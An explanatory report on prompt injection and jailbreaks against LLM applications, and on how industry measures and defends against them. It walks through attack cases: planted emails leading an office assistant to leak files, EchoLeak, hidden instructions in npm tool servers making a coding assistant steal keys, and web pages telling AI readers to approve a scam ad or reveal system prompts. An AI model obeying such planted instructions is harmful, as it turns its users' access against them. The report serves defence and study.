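# How the cybersecurity industry defends applications built on large language models against prompt-based attacks

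## What prompt-based attacks are and who defends against them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. An LLM application, such as a chatbot, email assistant or coding tool, sends text to an LLM and uses the reply. A prompt-based attack is any attempt to make an LLM application misbehave through the text or images it processes. Such attacks can work because the model's reply depends on its input. The attacker only needs a way to get text or images to the model, and doesn't need a stolen password or a bug in the program code.

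The best-known name for these attacks, prompt injection, dates from 2022, when most LLM products offered a conversation between one person and one model. Companies have since connected models to mailboxes, document stores and the open web. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that, as a result, a conversation may now include content from many sources, some of them hostile.

### One prompt, many authors

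An office assistant built on a large language model might read an employee's email and calendar, search the company's files and send messages. Its developer has written a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe the assistant's job and limits. When the employee asks for a summary of new email and notes for the two o'clock meeting, the application puts this request after the system prompt and sends both to the model as one text.

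Because the model cannot open a mailbox itself, it outputs a request for the new messages in a fixed format. Ordinary program code fetches them, adds them to the end of the text and calls the model again. The fetched text is called tool output, and calendar entries and company documents are added the same way. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the employee or an action such as sending a message. An application that chooses actions and carries them out through tools in this way is called an agent. By the last round, the model is processing a single sequence that contains text from the developer, the employee and everyone who wrote to the employee that morning.

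The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the weaknesses of LLM applications in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. Anyone who can supply data can therefore try to supply instructions.

The way a language model processes text does little to separate instructions from data. The model first splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model gives a token the same embedding whether it occurs in an instruction or in a document. The model therefore has to infer from context which passages to follow as instructions, a skill it learns imperfectly in training. Developers can add labels, such as special tokens around a document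 or a sentence stating that what follows is data. Labels make the model more likely to infer correctly, but they are part of the same input, and no mechanism forces the model to act on them.

Suppose that one of the morning's emails comes from an outsider and also contains instructions for the assistant to find a confidential document and send it to an outside address. If the model treats these instructions as part of its job, it requests the file search and then the message, though the employee asked for neither. The application carries out both with the employee's access rights, so the file server records a permitted user opening a permitted file. The employee may see only the summary. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a real example called EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that allowed one email to make the assistant leak files.

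### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce output that the model's developer has forbidden. For example, an employee who tried to get weapon-making advice from an office AI assistant would be attempting a jailbreak, and the danger would mostly be to people outside the conversation.

In a direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the application developer's instructions to the model. The attacker is again the user, but the target is now the business that runs the application. The possible aims NIST lists include extracting the system prompt, obtaining private information that the application gave the model for other purposes, and manipulating the tools the model can call. The two attacks overlap, because a user may have to override the system prompt to reach forbidden content.

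In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the application later reads on a user's behalf. *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), introduced the concept. Until then, they wrote, researchers had assumed that the person prompting the model was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, hold personal data and send email, as the office assistant does. Indirect injection can also serve purposes other than stealing data. For example, a job applicant can hide text in a CV in the hope that a recruiter's screening system will obey it and approve the application.

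A company can defend against a hostile user by checking identities, limiting the number of queries and closing accounts. But in an indirect attack, the account belongs to the victim, and NIST notes that the primary user is often the one harmed. The attacker has no account to close and only needs to change something the application will read. If the application is an email assistant, the attacker can do this by sending an email.

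Organisations define "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI reserves the term for attacks by third parties. NIST also applies it to attacks by users, and groups jailbreaks with direct injections as "direct prompting attacks". One organisation's success rate for "prompt injection" may therefore include attacks that another would leave out.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

NIST describes the flaw behind prompt injection as similar to the one behind SQL injection, an older attack on web applications. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Early web applications pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into an SQL query, so a visitor who knew the syntax could type something that the database would execute as a command. The remedy was the parameterised query, or prepared statement. The programmer fixes the query in advance, with placeholders for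 the visitor's input, and the database engine treats whatever fills them as values, never as commands. The similarity between the two flaws might suggest that prompt injection has a similar remedy.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. It was written by David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public body that advises British organisations on cyber security. A database executes instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. A parameterised query only has to enforce this existing distinction. A language model makes no such distinction; it repeatedly predicts the next token from the text so far. In David C's account, training a model to favour instructions, marking passages as data and screening for attacks all try to add a distinction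 that the technology lacks.

David C proposes thinking of the model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". The older term, "confused deputy", comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Hardy described the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so engineers had given it permission to write to files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

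This happened without a break-in because the compiler held authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would use the company's capability for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, so a customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct output there.

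The office assistant is in the compiler's position. It has the employee's access to files and messages, and it processes text from strangers who have no such access. But the author of a compiler knows which line of code writes the statistics and which writes the debugging output, and can give each the right authority. A language model has no line of code that marks where it stops acting for the employee and starts acting for the sender of an email, because it uses all the text at once to generate a request to send a message. David C therefore calls a classical confused deputy curable and a language model inherently confusable. The NCSC advises defenders to design for residual risk, which remains after all chosen defences are in place, and to forgo the application if that risk is intolerable.

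David C says in one place that the risk cannot be mitigated and in others that it may never be, at least not as fully as SQL injection. The evidence favours the weaker claim, because the argument describes current models, which researchers are trying to change. Zverev and colleagues changed the embedding step so that a token inside an instruction keeps its usual embedding, while the same token inside data has its embedding turned by a fixed rotation (the numbers are taken in pairs and each pair is turned by 90 degrees). The application declares which text is data, so the model no longer has to infer it, and fine-tuning trains the model to use the difference.

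They tested the design on six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, and compared them with versions of the same models that relied on marker tokens and a written explanation. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, and on a harder variant of that test from 45% to 36%. The training included no examples of attacks, so the gains come from the architecture. They still fall far short of the guarantee that a parameterised query provides. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the enterprise software company Red Hat, nevertheless treats the design as a sign that the lesson of SQL partly carries over: the application should specify what is data, and the model should have a structural way to represent it.

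OpenAI instead compares prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of people by pretext and false authority. According to its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, and an agent is like a customer service worker whom strangers try to talk into giving refunds. Employers expect some of those attempts to succeed, so they cap the refunds. The Decoder called an earlier version of this comparison misleading in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

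Both framings lead to much the same practice, which is to limit what a successful attack can do, but they differ on how much smarter models will help. If prompt injection is a kind of persuasion, better judgment should help models resist it. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. It reports that models have already become less vulnerable to the crude attacks of 2023, and that attackers have moved on to subtler ones. If the problem is instead the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, greater intelligence may make successful attacks rarer without ever ruling them out.

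### Four groups of defenders

NIST observes that one organisation often trains a model, another hosts it and others build applications on it. Each controls a part of the defence that the others cannot access.

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control training, so they can teach a model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of intended model behaviour, sets out such a ranking, called the "chain of command". When instructions conflict, OpenAI's outrank the application developer's, which outrank the user's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that its production models do not yet fully follow the document, partly because no training process can cover every situation. For their own products, model developers also run monitoring, pay outsiders who report flaws, and carry out red-teaming, authorised testing in which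 people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. However, they cannot know whether a given company's assistant should trust a given mailbox.

Security vendors sell defences that other companies place around a model. Their main product is the detector, a classifier or model that screens text and flags suspected attacks. They market it as a guardrail, prompt shield or AI firewall. Red Hat calls such filters the most common defence against prompt injection. A detector could stop the outsider's email before the office assistant processes it. The vendor controls neither the model's training nor the assistant's permissions, so it can do nothing about an attack that the detector misses. The NCSC warns buyers against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

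The enterprise that deploys an application decides what the application can read and do. It chooses the model, connects the mailbox and the file store, and decides whether the application can send messages outside the company and which actions need a person's approval. Red Hat argues that decisions about trust belong at this level because a system's architects know where each stream of data comes from and the model's trainers do not. The enterprise also bears most of the loss when an attack succeeds, and it often lacks the specialists that the other groups employ.

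Public and standards bodies publish documents on AI security but don't run any of these systems. The NCSC and NIST provide guidance and definitions, and ETSI, a European standards organisation, has issued baseline security requirements for AI. OWASP (2026), a volunteer security community whose AI project has industry sponsors and more than 30,000 members, ranks prompt injection as the top risk to LLM applications. These documents give buyers and auditors shared terms, but a company can usually ignore them unless a law, contract or insurer requires compliance.

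### How defenders measure attacks and defences

The evidence that these groups publish often reports a detection rate, which is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Neither is informative alone, since a detector that flagged every email would have a perfect detection rate but make the office assistant useless.

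The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. It measures the whole system, while the detection rate measures one layer. An email that gets past a detector still fails if the model ignores it or the assistant has no permission to send the file. The success rate depends heavily on conditions. OpenAI reports that one attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers disclosed in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request, but does not say how many trials that figure is based on.

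The number of attempts matters as much. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testers also distinguish static attacks, which come from a fixed list, from adaptive ones, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. A low success rate for static attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can see what failed and try again.

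## Judging how serious the threat is

A company with several LLM applications has to decide how much to spend on defending them and which to defend first. Both decisions depend on how often attackers will try, how often they will succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. The company can estimate the damage itself, because it knows what each application can read and do. To estimate how often attacks will happen and succeed, it has to rely on public evidence, such as rankings by practitioners, records of past incidents, scans of the web and reports from criminal forums. In 2026 these sources supported different conclusions.

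### Practitioners' fears and recorded incidents

OWASP released its Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 on 3 August. Earlier editions relied entirely on the judgment of practitioners, hundreds of whom voted on which risks matter most. For the new edition, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project built classifiers to process these records and found 6,639 detailed enough to categorize. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to consider in the decision.

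The vote still counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders said they chose this weighting because the list is meant to express a consensus, which a single noisy year of data could wrongly override. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry up or down when the vote and the incident data were far apart.

The practitioner vote and the incident record were furthest apart on two entries. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, and it kept first place in the final list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes misinformation (false or unsupported output that people or programs then act on) as near the bottom of the vote and near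 the top of the incident record. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh.

Excessive agency means giving an application more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. It rose from sixth place to third, and in this case the vote matched the record. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security vendor that backs the project, said in OWASP's announcement that enterprises can see from this match where to start.

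Practitioners' votes account for three-quarters of the ranking's weight, so prompt injection's first place mainly reflects how worried they are. They may be right to worry, but the ranking is poor evidence of how often attacks succeed.

### Why the incident count might be low

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and concludes that a low count means the defences are working.

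The count alone cannot support either claim, because on this reading both a high count and a low count would be reasons to rank prompt injection first. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with other industry reports. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the systems around the models must be stopping the attacks. Yet few companies appear to have invested much in those systems. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1% of enterprises had a dedicated budget for AI security. If attackers were trying hard and only good defences were stopping them, the poorly defended majority of companies should still be having incidents.

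Perhaps the threat is serious and nobody reports the attacks. An attack on an office assistant can look like normal use, both in the logs and to the employee. A chatbot's false answer is easier to see, which may be one reason why more of the recorded incidents involve misinformation. Vulnerability databases are also incomplete, because they mostly list flaws in products that many customers share. They may list a flaw such as EchoLeak whether or not anyone used it against a customer, but an attack on an assistant that a company built for itself would usually not appear.

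Some attacks may also be recorded under another name, because prompt injection is a cause and several other categories on the list describe results. When a planted email makes an assistant send out a confidential file, a classifier could reasonably label the incident as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency.

Under the remaining explanations, the low count is accurate. Google suggested in an April 2026 post on real-world attacks that they have not been worth the effort, because indirect injection seemed exotic and difficult, and AI systems often could not carry out a malicious action reliably even after a successful attack. If that is right, incidents will rise as agents become more capable and gain more permissions. A sceptic would say instead that the industry overrates the threat, and that incidents will stay rare because models are getting better at resisting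 attacks and criminals have easier ways to break into systems.

Different data would separate these explanations:

- If strong defence keeps the count low, companies' logs should contain many serious attempts that failed, and attacks should succeed more often where defences are weak.
- If under-reporting keeps it low, an audit of complete logs from a random sample of applications should uncover successful attacks that nobody had noticed.
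- If the cause is a shortage of worthwhile targets, serious attempts should be rare everywhere now and become more common as agents gain access to money and files.
- If the threat is overrated, attacks should remain rare even against weakly defended agents with valuable permissions.

Wrong labels are the easiest to check, since a reviewer only has to reread the records and mark every case in which injected text played a part. The other tests require logs that companies keep private. Scans of the public web can partly replace those logs, because they can find an instruction planted on a page even if every application that reads it ignores it. Failed attacks like these may not appear in an incident database.

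### What researchers found on the public web

The fullest published figures come from an academic scan by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They also searched 3,346 records from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 31,206 matches. A partly manual review removed about half, because the phrases also occur in tutorials, news articles and documentation. The remaining 15,387 instructions were spread over 11,722 pages. About eight in every million of the Common Crawl pages contained one.

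Very few of the instructions would threaten the office assistant. In 8,469 cases, the aim was to make the AI system reading the page produce garbage, such as random numbers. About 4,100 instructions were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 to expose bots, and 1,500 to promote a product, person or source. An instruction could belong to more than one group. Only 157 were meant to make an application run a harmful command, and 13 to extract data, nine of them by asking for the system prompt. Khodayari and colleagues class the garbage instructions as offensive, but the main targets are crawlers and scrapers, so many of these instructions may come from site owners who object to machines copying their pages.

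The team also ran 5,200 trials with 13 models to test whether they obey such instructions. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at up to 8%. Compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The instructions were mostly crude ones already on the web, so these rates are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. It first looked for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and had people review the results. Most of what it found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages contained attempts to steal data, using less sophisticated techniques than those researchers had published in 2025. Others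 contained commands to delete the user's files, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work.

The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals for any group, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

Two security vendors reached more alarming conclusions from smaller collections. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own monitoring data. It omits the number of pages scanned and attacks detected, but describes 12 cases, rating three critical and five high in severity. Across all detections, the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past an AI content moderator (9.5%).

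The severity ratings depend on what a page's author wanted and on the harm that would follow if an application obeyed, but not on how likely an application is to obey. This accounts for much of the difference in tone between Google and Unit 42. When a web page tells an AI system to delete data, Google sees a probable prank or experiment, while Unit 42 sees a critical attack. A defender needs both judgments, because an instruction written as a joke would still do damage if an agent with the right permissions followed it.

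One of Unit 42's cases does have a clear criminal motive. In December 2025 it reported a page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. Unit 42 called this the first reported case of its kind, but it knew of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer in actual use.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026), Sewani describes ten verified prompt injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites by searching for four phrases. He does not say how many pages were searched. Five of the ten could lead to a stolen access key, an unwanted payment, deleted files or a visit to an administrator's page if an agent obeyed them. The others are milder, and one asks for a poem about corn. The attempt to steal a key may be a puzzle, because it mentions a "flag", the usual term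 for the hidden prize in a hacking contest. Sewani documents no case in which an agent obeyed.

Sewani infers from wording shared between sites that organised tools are behind some of these pages, but copying is a simpler explanation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and the most common template is only a request for random numbers. Both vendors' collections include a site with a request for a $5,000 payment, so adding their totals would count it twice.

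All four reports count instructions, not victims. Three of them began by searching for known phrases, so they would miss an instruction written like an ordinary business message. That is a serious gap if OpenAI is right that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their cases directly tell the model to drop its task, but many of the phrases they searched for were commands of that kind. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and any page behind a login. None of the scans covered private email, calendars or shared documents, which supply most of the office assistant's outside content.

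### Criminal tools and one working attack

Evidence from outside the public web suggests more serious intent. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that criminals on closed forums were discussing indirect prompt injection more often and were developing and advertising tools for it. The advertised techniques include planting instructions in calendar invitations and using them alongside malicious advertising. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that sellers charge by subscription. The advertisements suggest that sellers expect customers, but they do not establish that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully, and sellers on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate.

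Sophos describes an attack that went further, using at least 19 malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, with names that resembled those of real developer tools. When a developer installed one, it added a rogue tool server to the developer's AI assistant. Instructions hidden in the server then made the assistant collect passwords and keys for cloud services and send them to the attacker. Sophos considers attacks on AI development tools a current threat, and most other threats to AI systems emerging or largely confined to demonstrations.

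This case also shows why the incident count is hard to interpret. The attacker already had code running on the developer's machine and used prompt injection only for the theft that followed. A database might list the incident as a supply chain attack, and a scan of web pages would not find it.

The findings make it less likely that strong defences are the main reason for the low number of incidents, at least on the web. The scan of more than a billion pages found only a handful of serious attempts, and there would be more if attackers were trying hard and failing. Good defences might discourage some attackers, but that would not explain why they also ignore the many companies with weak defences. A shortage of worthwhile targets is a better explanation, because most attempts so far are crude but there are signs of growing interest. The evidence for that growth is one percentage from Google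 and a set of advertisements, so the sceptic's view is still possible. Under-reporting is also possible, because nobody has published a comparable scan of corporate email.

OWASP's decision to rank prompt injection first therefore does not mean that a company will suffer an attack this year. But the company should not assume that the present low rate of attacks will last, because its applications may be in use for years and the cost of attacking them is falling.

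### Three versions of the office assistant

Since the frequency of attacks is so uncertain, a company does better to rank its applications by exposure, meaning what an outsider could reach and what could happen next. One common test is whether an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination that the developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports Willison's argument that the three together make prompt injection critically exploitable. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and OWASP contributor, cautions in the same piece that attacks have worked with only two of the three. The test is therefore useful for setting priorities, but an application that lacks one of the three is not necessarily safe.

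**No outside content.** The least exposed version of the office assistant works only with what the employee types and with company policies that outsiders cannot edit, so a third party has nowhere to plant an instruction. The employee could still attempt a jailbreak or a direct injection, but gains little if the assistant holds only information the employee could already open. The low ranking no longer applies if an employee pastes in outside content, such as a stranger's email, or if the company opens the assistant to the public and so to users it does not know.

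**Outside content without actions.** The next version reads incoming email and writes summaries, but it cannot search files or send anything. An attacker can now corrupt the summary, for example by leaving out a warning or making a fraudulent invoice look routine. Gibney demonstrated this at Forcepoint in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, a laboratory test of a single summariser with no protection. The damage still depends on a person believing the summary and acting on it, and that person may notice something is wrong.

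Sewani considers an AI system that can only summarise to be low-risk. Before accepting that, a company has to check that the summary is the only thing that leaves the model. Invicti notes that OWASP's new list covers display software that automatically fetches outside resources mentioned in a model's output, which can carry private data out of the company. An assistant with such a display can communicate with the outside even without a tool for doing so.

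**Outside content with actions.** The full version reads email from strangers, searches confidential files and sends messages, so it has all three parts of the trifecta. An instruction in an email can cause a leak without the employee deciding anything further. OWASP's vote and its incident record also suggest that this setup is a serious risk, since excessive agency turns a model's error into an action. Exposure depends on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can write only to colleagues is less exposed than one that can write to anyone, and one that can make payments is more exposed than either.

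A calculation with invented figures shows how much the ranking matters for spending. Suppose a defence costs $20,000 a year and halves the chance of a successful attack. If a leak from the full assistant would cost $1 million, the defence pays for itself once the yearly chance of a leak without it exceeds 4% (half of 4% of $1 million is $20,000). If a corrupted summary would cost $20,000, the defence would save only $10,000 a year on the summarising version, even if one successful attack a year were certain without it. A company cannot learn from published measurements whether its own risk is above 4%, but it can still see that the full assistant should come first.

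## Limiting what a deceived application can do

The NCSC and OWASP recommend assuming that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and limiting the damage it can do when that happens. For the full office assistant, this means starting with limits on what a malicious email can make the model do, rather than with keeping such emails away from it.

### Why containment comes before detection

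David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that applies fixed rules to the system's actions. If a mail server blocks outgoing mail to every address outside the company, no wording in an email can change that. A filter for known malicious phrases offers no such guarantee, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in a way the filter doesn't recognize.

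To find out what needs limiting, he suggests imagining that the attacker can use the model's tools directly. For the office assistant, that means an outsider who can search the employee's files and use the employee's mailbox. If the company could not tolerate this, it has to remove or restrict some of the tools.

OWASP's 2026 list similarly advises designers to expect attackers to get past the model's instruction boundary eventually, and to constrain both what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP has also accepted a donated Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend its guidance to controls that operate while an agent is running.

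David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. A company avoids some of that trouble by limiting what an assistant can do before launch, since staff will resist losing functions they already use.

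### Permissions, connections and sandboxes

**Fewer tools and narrower permissions.** OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a mail assistant whose only job is to summarise incoming messages. Its developer chose a ready-made extension that can also send messages, so a malicious email can make the assistant search the inbox and forward what it finds. The developer could prevent this with an extension that only reads mail, a login that grants read-only access, or a requirement that the user press "send" on every draft. The read-only login protects the user even if the extension has a bug, because the mail service enforces it.

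OWASP recommends that the mail server, file store or database check every request itself, so that the model never decides what it is allowed to do. The assistant should also connect under the identity of the employee using it, because a deceived assistant with a shared administrator account can open everybody's files.

Limiting an application's tools and permissions mostly takes development work. Developers have to write a narrow tool for each job instead of one general tool that runs any system command, and they have to remove tools left over from trials. A company still cannot withhold permissions that the task requires. A full office assistant has to read files and send mail, so a planted instruction can make it mail files to an attacker. A limit on messages per hour would slow a leak and give the company time to notice, but it would not stop the first message.

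David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, an assistant cannot search the company's files while it processes an email from an outsider who has no access to them. Ordinary code has to record who wrote each piece of text and switch tools off accordingly.

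This rule would stop the leak in the running example, but it would also stop some legitimate work. An employee might ask the assistant to answer a customer's email using internal documents, which requires it to read both together. The rule also depends on knowing who wrote the text. A colleague's email may quote a stranger, and an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account.

**Blocking outbound connections.** A planted instruction cannot send data to an attacker if the application has no route to the attacker. A company can restrict the addresses an assistant may write to and the websites it may contact. Web addresses need particular care because a request for a page can carry private information in the address itself. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can act on websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that fixed code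 restricts the web addresses the agent's model generates to known, public ones.

These restrictions make an agent less useful for research and for any task that involves a new contact. They also don't stop data from leaving through permitted routes. If the agent may edit a document that an outsider can read, an attacker could trick it into writing company data there.

**Sandboxing.** A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the files, tools and network connections that its owner has allowed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends sandboxing every agent where possible. One of its examples is an agent that answers questions about a company's database by writing and running Python code. The sandbox keeps harmful code away from other systems without making the agent less useful,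 but the agent's answers can still reveal data from the database.

Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes several products, including nono, which uses the operating system's kernel to block access to sensitive files and keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's memory. The model cannot override these protections. OpenClaw, an agent program, can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but users have to turn this on, and according to its documentation, the containers don't isolate the calls perfectly.

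Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxing suits coding agents best, since much of the damage they can do is to the machine they run on. It helps less with the office assistant, which can do damage through the mail server and file store that it has to reach from inside any sandbox.

### How carefully people review requests

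A company can also require a person to approve consequential actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file. OWASP advises building the approval step into the tool or the system behind it. If the model had to trigger this step, a prompt-based attack might prevent it from doing so.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect approval to work fairly well for a desktop email assistant, where the employee can read the draft before it is sent. Review is harder through a voice interface, and even a careful reader can miss a leak that is not visible in the text. Tired or overloaded reviewers may also approve unsafe actions.

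Claude Code, a coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

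Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The result may not apply exactly to email, but it is strong evidence against relying on frequent, routine approvals.

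Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A sensible compromise for the office assistant is to let it read and draft freely and ask for approval only before it sends a message, showing the user the recipient and the full text. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

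### Meta's Rule of Two

The controls so far can be combined in many ways, and a developer needs some method of deciding when the combination is strict enough. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one. Within a session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

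An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval, or start a new session with an empty context. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than his third condition because it also covers actions such as deleting a file.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like the office assistant. Each permitted combination removes a different function:

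| Combination | What the office assistant can still do | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Search files, send messages and read email from trusted senders | Summaries of email from strangers, and replies to it |
| A and C | Read and send messages in a test mailbox without private data | Help with the real inbox, calendar and files |
| A and B | Read all email, search files and draft replies | Sending to untrusted recipients without approval |

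Combining A and C hardly suits this product, because an employee's inbox is private data. B and C would suit an assistant for internal work if the company can reliably identify trusted senders. A and B preserve most of the assistant's usefulness, so this combination is the natural choice for the full version.

Under A and B, Meta would let the assistant write to trusted recipients without approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that allowing unreviewed messages within the company prevents leaks to outsiders, but a deceived assistant could still ask another employee to approve a risky action or ignore a security alert. That employee would see a request from someone they trust. The company therefore has to decide whether to guard mainly against leaks or against impersonation as well.

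An agent may change combinations during a session if the change breaks the path from untrusted input to harmful action. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta acknowledges that some useful agents will not fit the rule, especially those that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of granting only the permissions a task needs. Red Hat warns that such schemes work only if the labels are correct, and that attackers may manipulate a source that used to be trustworthy.

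### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

The Rule of Two makes an agent safer by removing one of three properties. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, proposes CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design that keeps all three and controls how they interact. CaMeL builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

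Imagine that the employee asks the office assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to Priya, a colleague. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. A privileged model receives the employee's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
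3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. The privileged model can refer to this value by name in its program but never sees it.
4. The interpreter tracks where the value goes. Anything computed from untrusted or confidential data keeps the corresponding label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policy. It allows the date to go to Priya, but would refuse to send a confidential file to an outside address.

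An instruction in the supplier's email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email. The instruction can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong date, which the assistant will then send to Priya.

The available measurements suggest that the policy checks greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports results on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents can complete simulated tasks and resist prompt injection. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's utility, a measure of how many tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands also built an agent in which similar checks are always on. It matched the utility of CaMeL without the checks, within the margin of error, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs (about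 0.15%). This suggests that strict tracking need not halve an agent's utility, though banking tasks are only one part of the benchmark.

Information-flow control makes agents less useful partly because labels spread. When an agent combines a stranger's email with a company report, the result carries both labels, and the policy may block it from most uses. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studies this effect by analysing arrangements of agents without running any language model. Dividing work among more agents reduces the spread of labels, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving sensitive tools only to particular agents also reduces the loss of usefulness. For example, a company could have one agent read email and another send it.

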